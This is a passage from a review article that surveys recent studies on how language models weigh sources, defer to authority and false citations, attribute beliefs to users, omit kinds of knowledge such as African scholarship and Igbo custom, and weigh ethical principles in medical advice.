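Next, the researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. The agent chose the worse result 68 percent of the time when that result came from a site it favoured and the better one came from a site it avoided. It chose the worse result 19 percent of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2 percent of the time when the better result came from the favoured site and the worse one from the avoided site. These figures are medians across agents and types of request. Someone who asks for a hotel with a pool and parking could end up with no parking because the agent favours the website that lists the hotel.

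The name alone probably doesn't account for all of that 68 percent, because listings from different sites also differ in ways not covered by a list of requirements. Hiding the names and web addresses weakened the preferences without removing them. A cleaner test swapped the names on otherwise unchanged listings. Agents chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried a favoured retailer's name. The effect was smaller for accommodation (3 to 24 points) and papers (9 to 21 points).

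One of two causes Song and colleagues propose for source preferences is that a site's name becomes a shortcut during training. If the better product often comes from Amazon, a model can learn to choose Amazon instead of checking the product. To test this, they trained three small models to choose between products from made-up retailers. When a particular retailer supplied the better product 80 percent of the time in training, the models later chose it in 70 to 75 percent of cases where both products were equally good. When it supplied the better product only 20 percent of the time, that fell to 25 to 29 percent. Training can therefore produce a source preference this way, but the experiment can't show that commercial agents acquired theirs like this.

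The other proposed cause is missing information. When a user specified a price and a listing omitted it, some agents reasoned that a favoured retailer usually has low prices. That is a fair guess, but it should matter less once the price is known. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both listings, all five models they tested chose the favoured retailer less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B still chose it about 94 percent of the time. The missing price therefore explains much of the preference in some models and very little in others.

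Training the three small models on examples in which Amazon and its competitors offered the better product equally often brought Amazon's share down from between 54 and 63 percent to about 50. Adding to the system prompt that the web address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. Adding that the *other* retailer was usually cheap cut the favoured retailer's share by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another, and a company would have to know which retailers its agent avoids. Supplying the missing price, when it is available, is a better remedy because the agent then has less to guess.

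### When an expert endorses the wrong answer

Authority can also mislead a model about a question it would have answered correctly. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, stating that a certain person thought a certain answer was right. In medicine, that person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The 11 models had at most 32 billion parameters. Mammen and colleagues report how many questions the models got right, which is a less direct measure than how often they accepted the wrong answer. Three examples show the pattern:

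| Model and subject | No endorsement | Most junior person endorses a wrong answer | Most senior person endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version), medicine | 54% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B, law | 46% | 31% | 6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, mathematics | 32% | 33% | 15% |

Seniority worked in both directions. When the physician endorsed the right answer, DeepSeek's score on the same medical exam rose to 92 percent.

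Some of the results are odd, however. Qwen2.5 14B got 30 percent of the mathematics questions right by itself and 41 percent when a professor endorsed a *wrong* answer. The wrong hint can't have taught the model mathematics, but it may have helped with the format, because Mammen and colleagues read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters instead of from written replies. The difference between a junior and a senior endorser is therefore more trustworthy than the difference between having an endorser and having none.

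In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) come closer to measuring an acceptance rate. They asked eight models trivia questions, let them reply freely, and then added a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note overturned 45 to 88 percent of the initially correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers, so this kind of deference isn't inevitable. Most models gave less weight to a user who claimed to be an expert than to the "verified source".

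But if the authority in a test is always wrong, a model that never defers to it will get the best score. The word "verified" implies that somebody has checked the answer, and by the formula above, a model should often defer to a source more reliable than itself. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls for tests that mix verified corrections with plausible false ones, so that researchers can tell a justified change of answer from gullibility.

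Shapira and colleagues compared how often recent models adopt an answer suggested by the user and one suggested by a source described as reliable. In half of their questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggested answer 78 percent of the time when it came from the user and 98 percent when it came from the reliable source. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 percent. Opus would look much better on a test with only wrong suggestions, but here it also rejected many correct ones. Neither model distinguished very sharply between the user and the reliable source.

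The same researchers found little sign that models agree with users to please them. The user's false belief had about the same effect on answers the user would see as on answers only a private grader would see. In open-weight models, removing a small set of weights that supported agreement with users also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. They conclude that the two behaviours partly rely on the same mechanisms, so reducing one risks damaging the other.

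Kumar and Chopra found more separation between deference to sources and deference to users. When they removed a direction associated with endorsement by a source from Qwen3.5's activations, acceptance of the source's wrong answers fell by 70 points, but acceptance of the user's fell by only 17. Removing the direction associated with users had the larger effect on acceptance of the user's answers. Both results could hold if a model represents who is speaking with separate signals but revises its answer through shared weights, though this is a conjecture. Whether or not it is correct, a developer who trains a model to stop agreeing with users can't assume that it will handle misleading search results any better, and needs to check that it still accepts good corrections.

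### What false citations do

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) combined true and false claims with real and invented citations. The claims covered general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Seven models responded, and another model, which had the correct labels, judged whether each response was wrong.

Attaching an invented citation to a *true* claim raised every model's error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini's error rate on true claims rose from 18 to 37 percent. General knowledge claims were affected most, with error rates of about 77 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 78 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, while legal claims were affected relatively little. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

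Deference to authority, which is how Khurana and colleagues describe this, doesn't explain it well, because the citation supports the true claim and should have made a deferential model right more often. Suspicion seems a better explanation for at least some of the models. The three whose errors on true claims rose most (Llama, GPT and Claude) were also the three that made fewer errors on false claims when an invented citation accompanied them, as one would expect if a dubious citation counted against the claim it was attached to. Half of the invented citations came from a different field than the claim. A careful reader would also be suspicious of a law article cited for a fact about a film, but would not necessarily doubt the fact. Suspicion can't explain everything, because in both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini invented citations increased errors on true and false claims alike.

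The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference, even though Khan and colleagues found that models strongly preferred some journals to others. The results may differ because Khan and colleagues had models compare two named sources, whereas here a model saw one citation at a time.

### The user's word about the user's own beliefs

Users are nearly always the best source on what they themselves believe. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models accept this by giving them statements of the form "I believe that X" and then asking, "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o was right 98.2 percent of the time when X was true and 64.4 percent when it was false.

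The published version of the study covered 24 models, largely from 2024 or earlier. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that the newer models were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. They tended to correct the user instead. With beliefs attributed to someone else ("Mary believes that…"), the drop was only 1.6 percent. The smaller drop is the relevant one for a psychiatrist who has a model summarise a patient's delusions, because the patient is a third person.

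Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person test on ten open-weight models with 18 phrasings. The weakness persists, but it varies widely between models. With "I believe", Gemma 3 27B was right on 100 percent of true claims and 97 percent of false ones, while the newer Qwen3.5 35B was right on 94 and 33 percent. The results also varied with phrasing. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones with "I believe", and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher on false claims. Nguyen and Salim didn't test any closed frontier models, so it is unclear how the leading assistants would do now.

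The researchers think the models confuse whether a user believes a claim with whether the claim is true. One model was asked whether a user who thought the First Crusade had set out to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule believed this. It answered no, pointing out that the rulers were Muslim. To test their explanation, the researchers told the models to answer the question about the user's belief and not to check facts. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48 to 81 percent, averaged over four phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think". Telling the models to check the facts lowered accuracy to 37 percent. The models can evidently do the task, but their habit of checking facts, which people usually want, interferes. A company that put the first instruction in its system prompt might get more faithful notes of what patients believe, but its assistant might also stop telling patients when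 a belief about their treatment is wrong.

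## Which kinds of knowledge do models leave out?

The tests of source preference gave the model the rival claims. Users more often ask open questions, and the answer determines what they hear about. They can check a false statement, but they have no reason to notice that a theory, a custom or a proof is missing if they have never heard of it.

### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that concern knowledge and understanding. She distinguishes two types, and *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies both to models. Testimonial injustice occurs when people believe a speaker less because of prejudice about who the speaker is. For example, in 2013 the city council of Flint, Michigan, decided to take the city's water from a polluted river. Residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap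 water, and officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a group's experience is hard to understand, or even to describe, because the wider culture lacks the concepts for it. Transgender people have often faced this in societies with little notion that gender can vary.

Kay and colleagues derive two forms of injustice in generative AI from each type. A model can repeat prejudiced accounts from its training text, or help someone fabricate new ones. It can also misrepresent experiences that it lacks the concepts to interpret. For example, an image generator showed Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors smiling at the camera like modern Americans. A model can also give some groups worse access to information. In an earlier study they cite, GPT-3.5 gave higher death tolls for Israeli airstrikes in Arabic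 than in Hebrew.

The airstrike example shows that the answer changed with the language of the question. It doesn't show which figure was right or that prejudice caused the difference, and Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice. Kay and colleagues address this partly by considering users, since on their account the injustice also requires people to trust the machine's version over that of the group it discredits. Testimonial injustice is therefore hard to establish from a model's answers alone. Omission is easier to establish, because a researcher can list what an answer might have contained and count how many of those items appear.

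### What counts as a tree

Some omissions come from assumptions about what exists, which philosophers call ontology. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) introduce the idea in *Ontologies in Design* by asking GPT-4o for a picture of a tree. It drew a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. When they added "I'm from Iran", the style became supposedly Iranian, but the tree was still an isolated trunk without roots.

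Haghighi and colleagues ask why the tree in a model's usual picture stops at the ground, whereas a critic looking only for cultural bias might ask for a more authentic Iranian landscape. A botanist may think of a tree as part of a network that exchanges water and carbon with fungi and other trees, and in some traditions a tree has a spirit. The usual picture isn't false, but it reflects only one view of where a tree ends, and nothing in it shows the user that there are others.

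The researchers looked for such assumptions in text by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard 14 questions. Some asked what an ontology is or which one the chatbot's training data reflected. Others asked "What is a human?" and then which ontologies would reject the chatbot's definition. At least two researchers independently read the answers and checked, among other things, whether an answer allowed for more than one account of reality and whether the chatbot applied the alternatives it described.

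All four chatbots treated a human as a biological individual. Some added philosophical or cultural definitions, but these also started from the individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western views. The chatbots also tended to name Western schools of thought one by one, while grouping others under broad headings such as "Indigenous ontologies".

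Haghighi and colleagues asked each question once and say that their exercise isn't an audit. All four chatbots are now obsolete, and a chatbot's statements about its own training data are poor evidence about that data. The exercise is still useful because the chatbots gave the alternatives when asked, which suggests that a model may have knowledge that its ordinary answers leave out. A good test has to distinguish the knowledge a model has from the knowledge that appears in its ordinary answers.

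### Counting the claims

Epistemic diversity is the range of valid claims, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model shows its users. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the part of it that concerns claims, using 27 models and 155 topics, from democracy and K-pop to historical events in 12 countries. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests on each topic, such as "write me an essay about" it. This produced 1.7 million responses.
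2. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, split the responses into 70 million separate claims.
3. A program grouped claims with the same meaning. It put two claims together if each implied the other, so "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one.
4. They calculated how many different claims the model effectively makes, taking into account how often it makes each one.

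For the last step they borrowed a measure that ecologists use for species. If *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*, then

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If one claim takes up 85 percent of its output and the other three take up 5 percent each, it scores about 1.8, because a reader will mostly see the first claim. A score twice as high means twice the effective number of claims.

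A fair comparison also has to allow for rare claims. Samples of equal size understate how much models differ in variety, because a varied model would still be producing new claims when the sampling stops, long after a repetitive one has run out. Wright and colleagues used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how much of each model's repertoire they had seen. They then trimmed the samples to the same estimated completeness.

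Diversity rose over successive generations in every model family except Qwen, with the largest increases for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Every model still scored below a simple baseline, the top 40 Google results for the topic. The search results scored 3,110 on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model. Giving models passages from web pages raised their scores by about 70 percent, from roughly 940 to 1,600. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same common statements.

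Web pages helped more with topics about the United States than with those about many other countries, and they helped more where the search results were more varied. Wright and colleagues searched from the US, so their results may have left out local pages.

They also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English article significantly more for five of the countries and the local one more for none. Some of this tilt is unsurprising, since the prompts were in English. The choice of topics may have added to it, because every topic had to have a reasonably good English article. Still, someone who asks in English about an event in another country is more likely to get the version that English speakers have written down.

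A larger weakness of this measure is that it doesn't check whether the claims are true. An invented battle adds as much to the score as a real one. Small models generally make more factual errors, so some of their extra diversity may be error. Error could also explain the rise in diversity between model generations, but newer models would have to invent more than older ones.

### Einstein again

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by counting only valid answers. They asked ten models for things like a short story about a well-known chemist or a proof that there are infinitely many primes. They compared the people named with Wikipedia's lists for each profession, and the proofs with known proof strategies.

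The models often repeated a few standard answers. In ten stories written from the same prompt, a model named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. Physicists were most often Einstein. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but a model asked ten times for a proof often gave Euclid's every time. All ten models together named only 2 to 24 percent of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. The repetition within ten stories is better evidence of narrowness than this low coverage, because the prompts asked for famous people and the lists include many obscure ones.

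Kirsten and colleagues call what a model offers by default its accessible diversity. They estimate its latent diversity by repeatedly asking for a new answer and ruling out the earlier ones. In the most extreme case, the accessible diversity was 1 percent of the latent diversity. Asking for several answers at once, or for another one in a follow-up message, also produced more valid names in every model they tested this way. But 71 percent of the names that Qwen 2.5 produced when asked repeatedly were invalid.

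These results are compatible with the rising diversity that Wright and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Wright and colleagues worded their requests in 200 ways and counted every claim in long responses, while Kirsten and colleagues repeated one request and counted only the person or proof that the model chose. A new model could make twice as many different claims about Einstein and still choose him every time. Wright and colleagues also compared models over time, whereas Kirsten and colleagues measured how narrow a group of models was at one point. Wright and colleagues' own comparison with web search suggests that diversity is still low despite rising for three years.

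Narrowness also does little harm in many single conversations. Euclid's proof is enough for a student who wants only one. Narrowness matters more when the student wants to learn several techniques, or when millions of people ask for a physicist and nearly all of them read about the same man.

### Knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson calls one possible long-term result of this repetition "knowledge collapse". *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. This could happen if people come to rely on chatbots, which show them less than libraries or web searches would. It could also happen if chatbot text fills the web and is used to train the next models, because whatever one generation of models omits would then be harder for the next to learn.

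The rising scores in Wright and colleagues' study are evidence that models released up to 2025 weren't collapsing. But Peterson's definition concerns the knowledge that reaches people. If users replace web search with a chatbot that offers a somewhat narrower range of knowledge, they see less than before, even if each new chatbot scores higher than the last.

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) simulated the second route. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. They then pooled and shuffled text generated by the copies and divided it among the copies for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the copies predicted real Wikipedia passages that weren't in the training data.

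A single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly as it trained on its own output. The 16 models started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. When the models were almost three times larger, a single model deteriorated faster and the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the deterioration, especially for the single model, but several models still did better in the long run.

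Hodel and West's explanation is that a model learns little from text like its own, whereas text from a model with different training can correct its errors. Their design makes this hard to isolate because each model in a larger group also trains on less of the degraded text. After further analyses, they concluded that the smaller share of data couldn't explain the whole effect.

This simulation differs greatly from the real world. The models had at most 355 million parameters, and commercial developers keep far more human writing in their training data. The copies differed only in which random portion of Wikipedia they were trained on, a much smaller difference than that between two cultures. The researchers measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia, and a model could do that well while its answers covered few points of view. The simulation supports having several differently trained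 models, but it doesn't show how many the world needs or how soon a monopoly would do harm.

### African knowledge and languages

Measures of overall diversity don't show whose knowledge is missing. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) looked for African scholarship in 112 outputs from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 96 were short stories about characters with different South African names, and 16 were answers to four questions about development, such as "How can African countries achieve development?"

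The answers recommended measures such as better governance, infrastructure and education, much as the World Bank might. Several noted that words like "underdeveloped" are contentious but still used them. None mentioned the theory that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, which Walter Rodney set out in 1972. None named Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or Achille Mbembe. Claude mentioned Dambisa Moyo's book against aid once, as an example of the debate over whether aid works.

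McKenna and Tshuma call their study exploratory and its findings suggestive. Sixteen answers are too few to give a reliable rate for any model, and they didn't report how many scholars from elsewhere the answers named. If a short answer names hardly any scholars, Amin's absence is weak evidence that it neglects African thought in particular. The absence of Rodney's argument is stronger evidence, because an answer could have included it without naming anyone. McKenna and Tshuma suggest that such work is too rare in the training data to appear in answers, but they also say that models can write about African thinkers when asked. Kirsten and colleagues' method of repeatedly asking for further answers could test whether models lack this knowledge or have it but leave it out of their first answers.

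In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge directly with 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. The researchers wrote the questions with native speakers and changed or removed any on which the speakers couldn't agree. Each question had a multiple-choice version and one that required an explanation.

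A native speaker graded the models' explanations for 59 questions. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the right option on 97 percent of these questions but gave a fully correct explanation on only 26 percent. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 87 and 2 percent. A model can often eliminate the wrong options without information about the custom, so multiple-choice tests can hide missing knowledge.

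For most of the eight models, the explanations were about as inaccurate in English as in Igbo, so poor command of Igbo can't explain the gap. Gemini's explanations, however, were more accurate in Igbo, which suggests it had some knowledge that English questions didn't bring out. Only one person graded the explanations, and all eight models are well behind those of late 2026.

Language is the main obstacle in some other tests. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about African social norms and taboos. Their accuracy was high in English but much lower in Yorùbá. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), which covers 15 African languages, open-weight models correctly answered almost none of the open-ended questions about images when the questions were in the native language or spoken aloud.

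A widely spoken language can have little text for a model to learn from. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and Icelandic about 320,000, yet Icelandic has a disproportionately large presence online. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compared the offline strength of 7,613 languages with their presence in web archives, Wikipedia and collections of AI data. About 27 percent were above the median for strength but below the median for online presence. Khanna and Li call these "Invisible Giants" and describe them as having millions of speakers, but a language can be above the median for strength with far fewer.

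### Left out because it is false?

A model should leave some claims out. Post-training that removes errors and abuse will also make answers more alike, and *Narrowing the Horizon* accepts that this narrowing is harmless. If a model rarely repeats a community's belief because the belief is mistaken, adding it would make the answer more diverse but less accurate.

This objection works against a simple count of claims, but it doesn't explain everything in these studies. Euclid's proof is no truer than the other 200, and some omissions begin with filters that don't check for truth. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines four filters of the kind developers use to remove hateful or sexual text before pretraining. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately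 picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so that figure probably overstates the filters' usual error rate.

Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual words caught 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages don't measure how much of all writing about each group the filters remove, but they do show that mentioning a group can be associated with removal for reasons unrelated to falsehood.

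The objection also conflates two kinds of claim. "Igbo families read a five-part kola nut as a sign" is a claim about Igbo custom, which native speakers can verify. Whether the nut foretells anything is a separate question. A model can describe the custom accurately without presenting the prediction as true, and the same distinction applies to traditional medicine.

To tell exclusion from accuracy, a researcher could collect true and false claims from a well-documented tradition and from a seldom-documented one. The claims would have to be equally important and specific, since a short answer may reasonably omit a minor detail. The researcher would then ask open questions and count how many of the claims appear. With 100 claims of each kind, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

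| Claims | If the model filters for accuracy | If it excludes a tradition |
|---|---|---|
| True, well documented | 60 appear | 60 appear |
| True, seldom documented | 60 appear | 15 appear |
| False, well documented | 5 appear | 5 appear |
| False, seldom documented | 5 appear | 5 appear |

Only the second row differs. The researcher could then ask the model directly to explain the true claims it left out. If it explains them correctly, it has the knowledge but doesn't offer it. If it can't, it probably lacks the knowledge. As the Igbo results show, multiple-choice questions wouldn't be enough for this step.

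Somebody still has to decide which claims are true, and the usual tests of accuracy can leave out the same kinds of knowledge. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined SimpleQA, an OpenAI test with 4,326 factual questions, each with one indisputable answer. Of its 128 questions about Colombia, 117 ask when a municipality was founded. A written record can settle that date, but the question leaves out the history of the people who lived there earlier. Zahra and colleagues write that every question requires proof from English-language archives, but this overstates their result, since they scored every question as relying "primarily" on English sources, with alternatives available. A fairer test would need those alternatives, namely written sources in other languages and oral knowledge that several members of the community have confirmed independently.

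## What values do models bring to medical advice?

Whether the 81-year-old should have his aneurysm repaired depends partly on how much his dread of a long recovery should count against the chance of extra years. Doctors make such judgements all the time, and many of them use four principles set out by the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress:

- Autonomy means respecting the patient's wishes and right to decide.
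- Beneficence means acting for the patient's good.
- Nonmaleficence means avoiding foreseeable harm to the patient.
- Justice means treating people fairly, including when resources are scarce.

These principles often conflict, and the framework doesn't rank them because any fixed ranking would be wrong in some cases. If autonomy always came first, a psychiatrist could never detain a suicidal patient who wanted to leave, and if avoiding harm always came first, no surgeon could cut into a patient. Each principle is a duty that another may outweigh in a particular case, so two good doctors can agree on the facts and still make different recommendations. If expert opinion is the baseline for such a case, it provides a range of acceptable answers.

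### Inferring values from choices

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) infer models' priorities from their choices in concrete dilemmas, because those choices often don't match the values the models state. Their instrument, VALUEPRISM, consists of 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain and may survive with serious disabilities. Her parents want treatment to continue, several clinicians think it has become disproportionate, and the law permits either course. The doctor must either continue intensive care or take her off the ventilator and keep her comfortable.

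GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from patients described in the medical literature. Physicians then reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest. For each principle, an option is tagged +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one option's tags from the other's gives a difference between −2 and +2 for each principle.

Chandak and colleagues assume that these differences determine the choice in the following way:

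ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = Σ *w*ᵥ*d*ᵥ

Here *p* is the probability of choosing an option, *d*ᵥ is the difference for principle *v*, and *w*ᵥ is the weight the decision-maker gives that principle. The left side is the log-odds of the choice. When the right side sums to zero, the probability is 50 percent, and a positive sum makes it higher.

One of the cases asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

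| Principle | Difference (hold minus discharge) | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Beneficence | +1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Justice | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum | | | 0 |

The considerations sum to zero, so this decision-maker chooses the hold half the time. If the weight of autonomy rises to 1.0, its product becomes −2.0, the sum falls to −1.0 and the probability of a hold drops to about 27 percent.

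In the study, the researchers know the differences and the choices, and they look for the weights that fit best. They convert these weights into shares that add up to 100 percent, which makes differences in weight look larger. In the example, doubling the weight of autonomy raises its share from 42 to 83 percent. The method also assumes that a decision-maker uses the same weights in every case, so a physician who defers to patients about dying but not about psychiatric care would look moderately committed to autonomy.

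### Consistent models, divided doctors

Chandak and colleagues gave the 50 cases to 12 models in January 2026. They told each model to answer as an experienced physician and recommend one of the two options, and they repeated every case ten times. Twenty-five US physicians also answered each case once. Neither the models nor the physicians saw the tags.

The physicians disagreed a great deal, with neither option getting more than 70 percent of their votes in 24 of the 50 cases. When asked repeatedly, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases, and it was no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians. Even when the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, about 99 percent of the replies recommended one of the options. The prompt still listed only two, so this only partly addresses the concern that the models were forced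 to choose. The replies did discuss both sides, mentioning on average 86 percent of the principles at stake, counting both sides equally.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models. Ten runs of one model resemble one doctor answering ten times, and nobody asked the physicians twice. An individual physician might be just as consistent. A fairer comparison is between each model's priorities and those of individual physicians:

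| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| Grok 4 | 8% | 43% | 9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

Chandak and colleagues measured how far each profile was from the pooled one. Eight of the 12 models were within the distance that included 95 percent of the individual physicians, so the researchers conclude that most models fall within the physicians' range. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that the researchers tested in July 2026, fell just inside the range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

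But this test measures only distance from the pooled physician profile, not direction. Several physicians were far from that profile because they gave autonomy much more weight, up to 81 percent. All 12 of the original models gave it less weight than the pooled physicians, and six gave it less than any of the 25 physicians. Two of those six, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.6, still passed the distance test. Relative to this panel, the models seem to have a domain bias towards overriding the patient, and describing most of them as "within the range" obscures this.

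The reliability of these results depends on the tags. Eight physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, and any two of them agreed only 59 percent of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all, and only 17 percent were about whether it promoted or violated one. When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the profiles with the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, so the exact shares are uncertain. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The panel also consisted of unpaid volunteers, mostly from US academic hospitals, and the models might look less unusual compared with doctors in a country where patients expect to be told what to do.

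### One adviser for everybody

A model with the priorities of an opinionated but respectable doctor could narrow the range of advice patients hear, even though they meet such doctors every day. Suppose that 55 of 100 surgeons would advise operating on a man like the father and 45 would advise waiting. Families who see different surgeons hear both views, and a family that seeks a second opinion has a good chance of hearing the other one. If all of them ask the same model, they may all be told to operate, and asking again will rarely change the answer. If the model weighs a value wrongly, the mistake also affects all the patients who rely on it. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture, which can arise even though the models differ from one another, because a patient usually consults only one.

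Variety among doctors isn't good in itself, however. Chandak and colleagues cite research by the economist David Cutler and others in which doctors' beliefs about treatment explained regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences did. The father doesn't benefit if his treatment depends on which surgeon is on duty. A model that recommended surgery at random 55 percent of the time would reproduce the surgeons' disagreement without helping any patient. Advice should vary with what the patient wants, so whether a model changes its recommendation when a patient states a preference matters more than whether it reproduces the variety among doctors.

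### When the patient states a preference

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on two cases based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added a sentence in which the patient expressed one of 12 preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life, or no preference. Each model then made a recommendation and rated how aggressive the recommendation was from 1 to 5.

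With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 on average, DeepSeek-R1 3.0, and Claude and Gemini 2.0. All four models reported acknowledging the patient's preference every time. Yet the ratings moved by only about half a point for Gemini and 1.1 points for DeepSeek, with the other two in between. Basu divides these shifts by four, the distance from one end of the scale to the other, to get a sensitivity index of 0.13 to 0.27. (The paper also describes them as 3 to 7 percent of the maximum, but half a point out of four is about 13 percent.)

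Basu also checked whether the recommendations shifted in the right direction for the eight preferences that clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment. DeepSeek's always did, Claude's and GPT-5.2's did 75 percent of the time, and Gemini's did 63 percent of the time.

The index probably makes the cautious models look less responsive than they are. A model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point, however strongly the patient wants less treatment, so it can't get near the maximum. It's also unclear how far the advice should move. A patient with chest discomfort who dislikes medicine may still need a heart test. The ratings came from the models themselves, no clinician checked them, and Basu ran each combination once.

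Two cases are too few to establish how any of these models usually behaves, but they show that a model can mention a preference without giving it much influence. A patient reading the reply would find this hard to detect. Basu also tried six prompts meant to make GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the heart case. The best two raised the number of preferences that moved the advice in the right direction from four out of eight to five.

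In VALUEPRISM, which covers a larger set of cases, Chandak and colleagues reversed statements about values in the case descriptions, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Three models departed from their usual recommendation in 23 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent when nothing had changed. Rewording the statements without changing their meaning had little effect. The models were therefore responding to the content, although they usually kept the same recommendation. Some of this consistency is reasonable, because the researchers reversed one statement at a time and left the other considerations in place.

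### Formulas that medicine has abandoned

Models can also pick up assumptions from medical writing that doctors have since rejected. The best-documented example is a race adjustment in the formulas for kidney function. Doctors usually use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), the first widely used formula, from 1999, also raised the estimate for Black patients, on the grounds that they had more muscle on average. The 2009 version multiplied their estimate by 1.159. A patient with an unadjusted estimate of 55 would get about 64 if recorded as Black, which is above the usual cutoff of 60 for reduced kidney function. The adjustment could therefore delay diagnosis and treatment. Kidney specialists recommended abandoning it in 2021.

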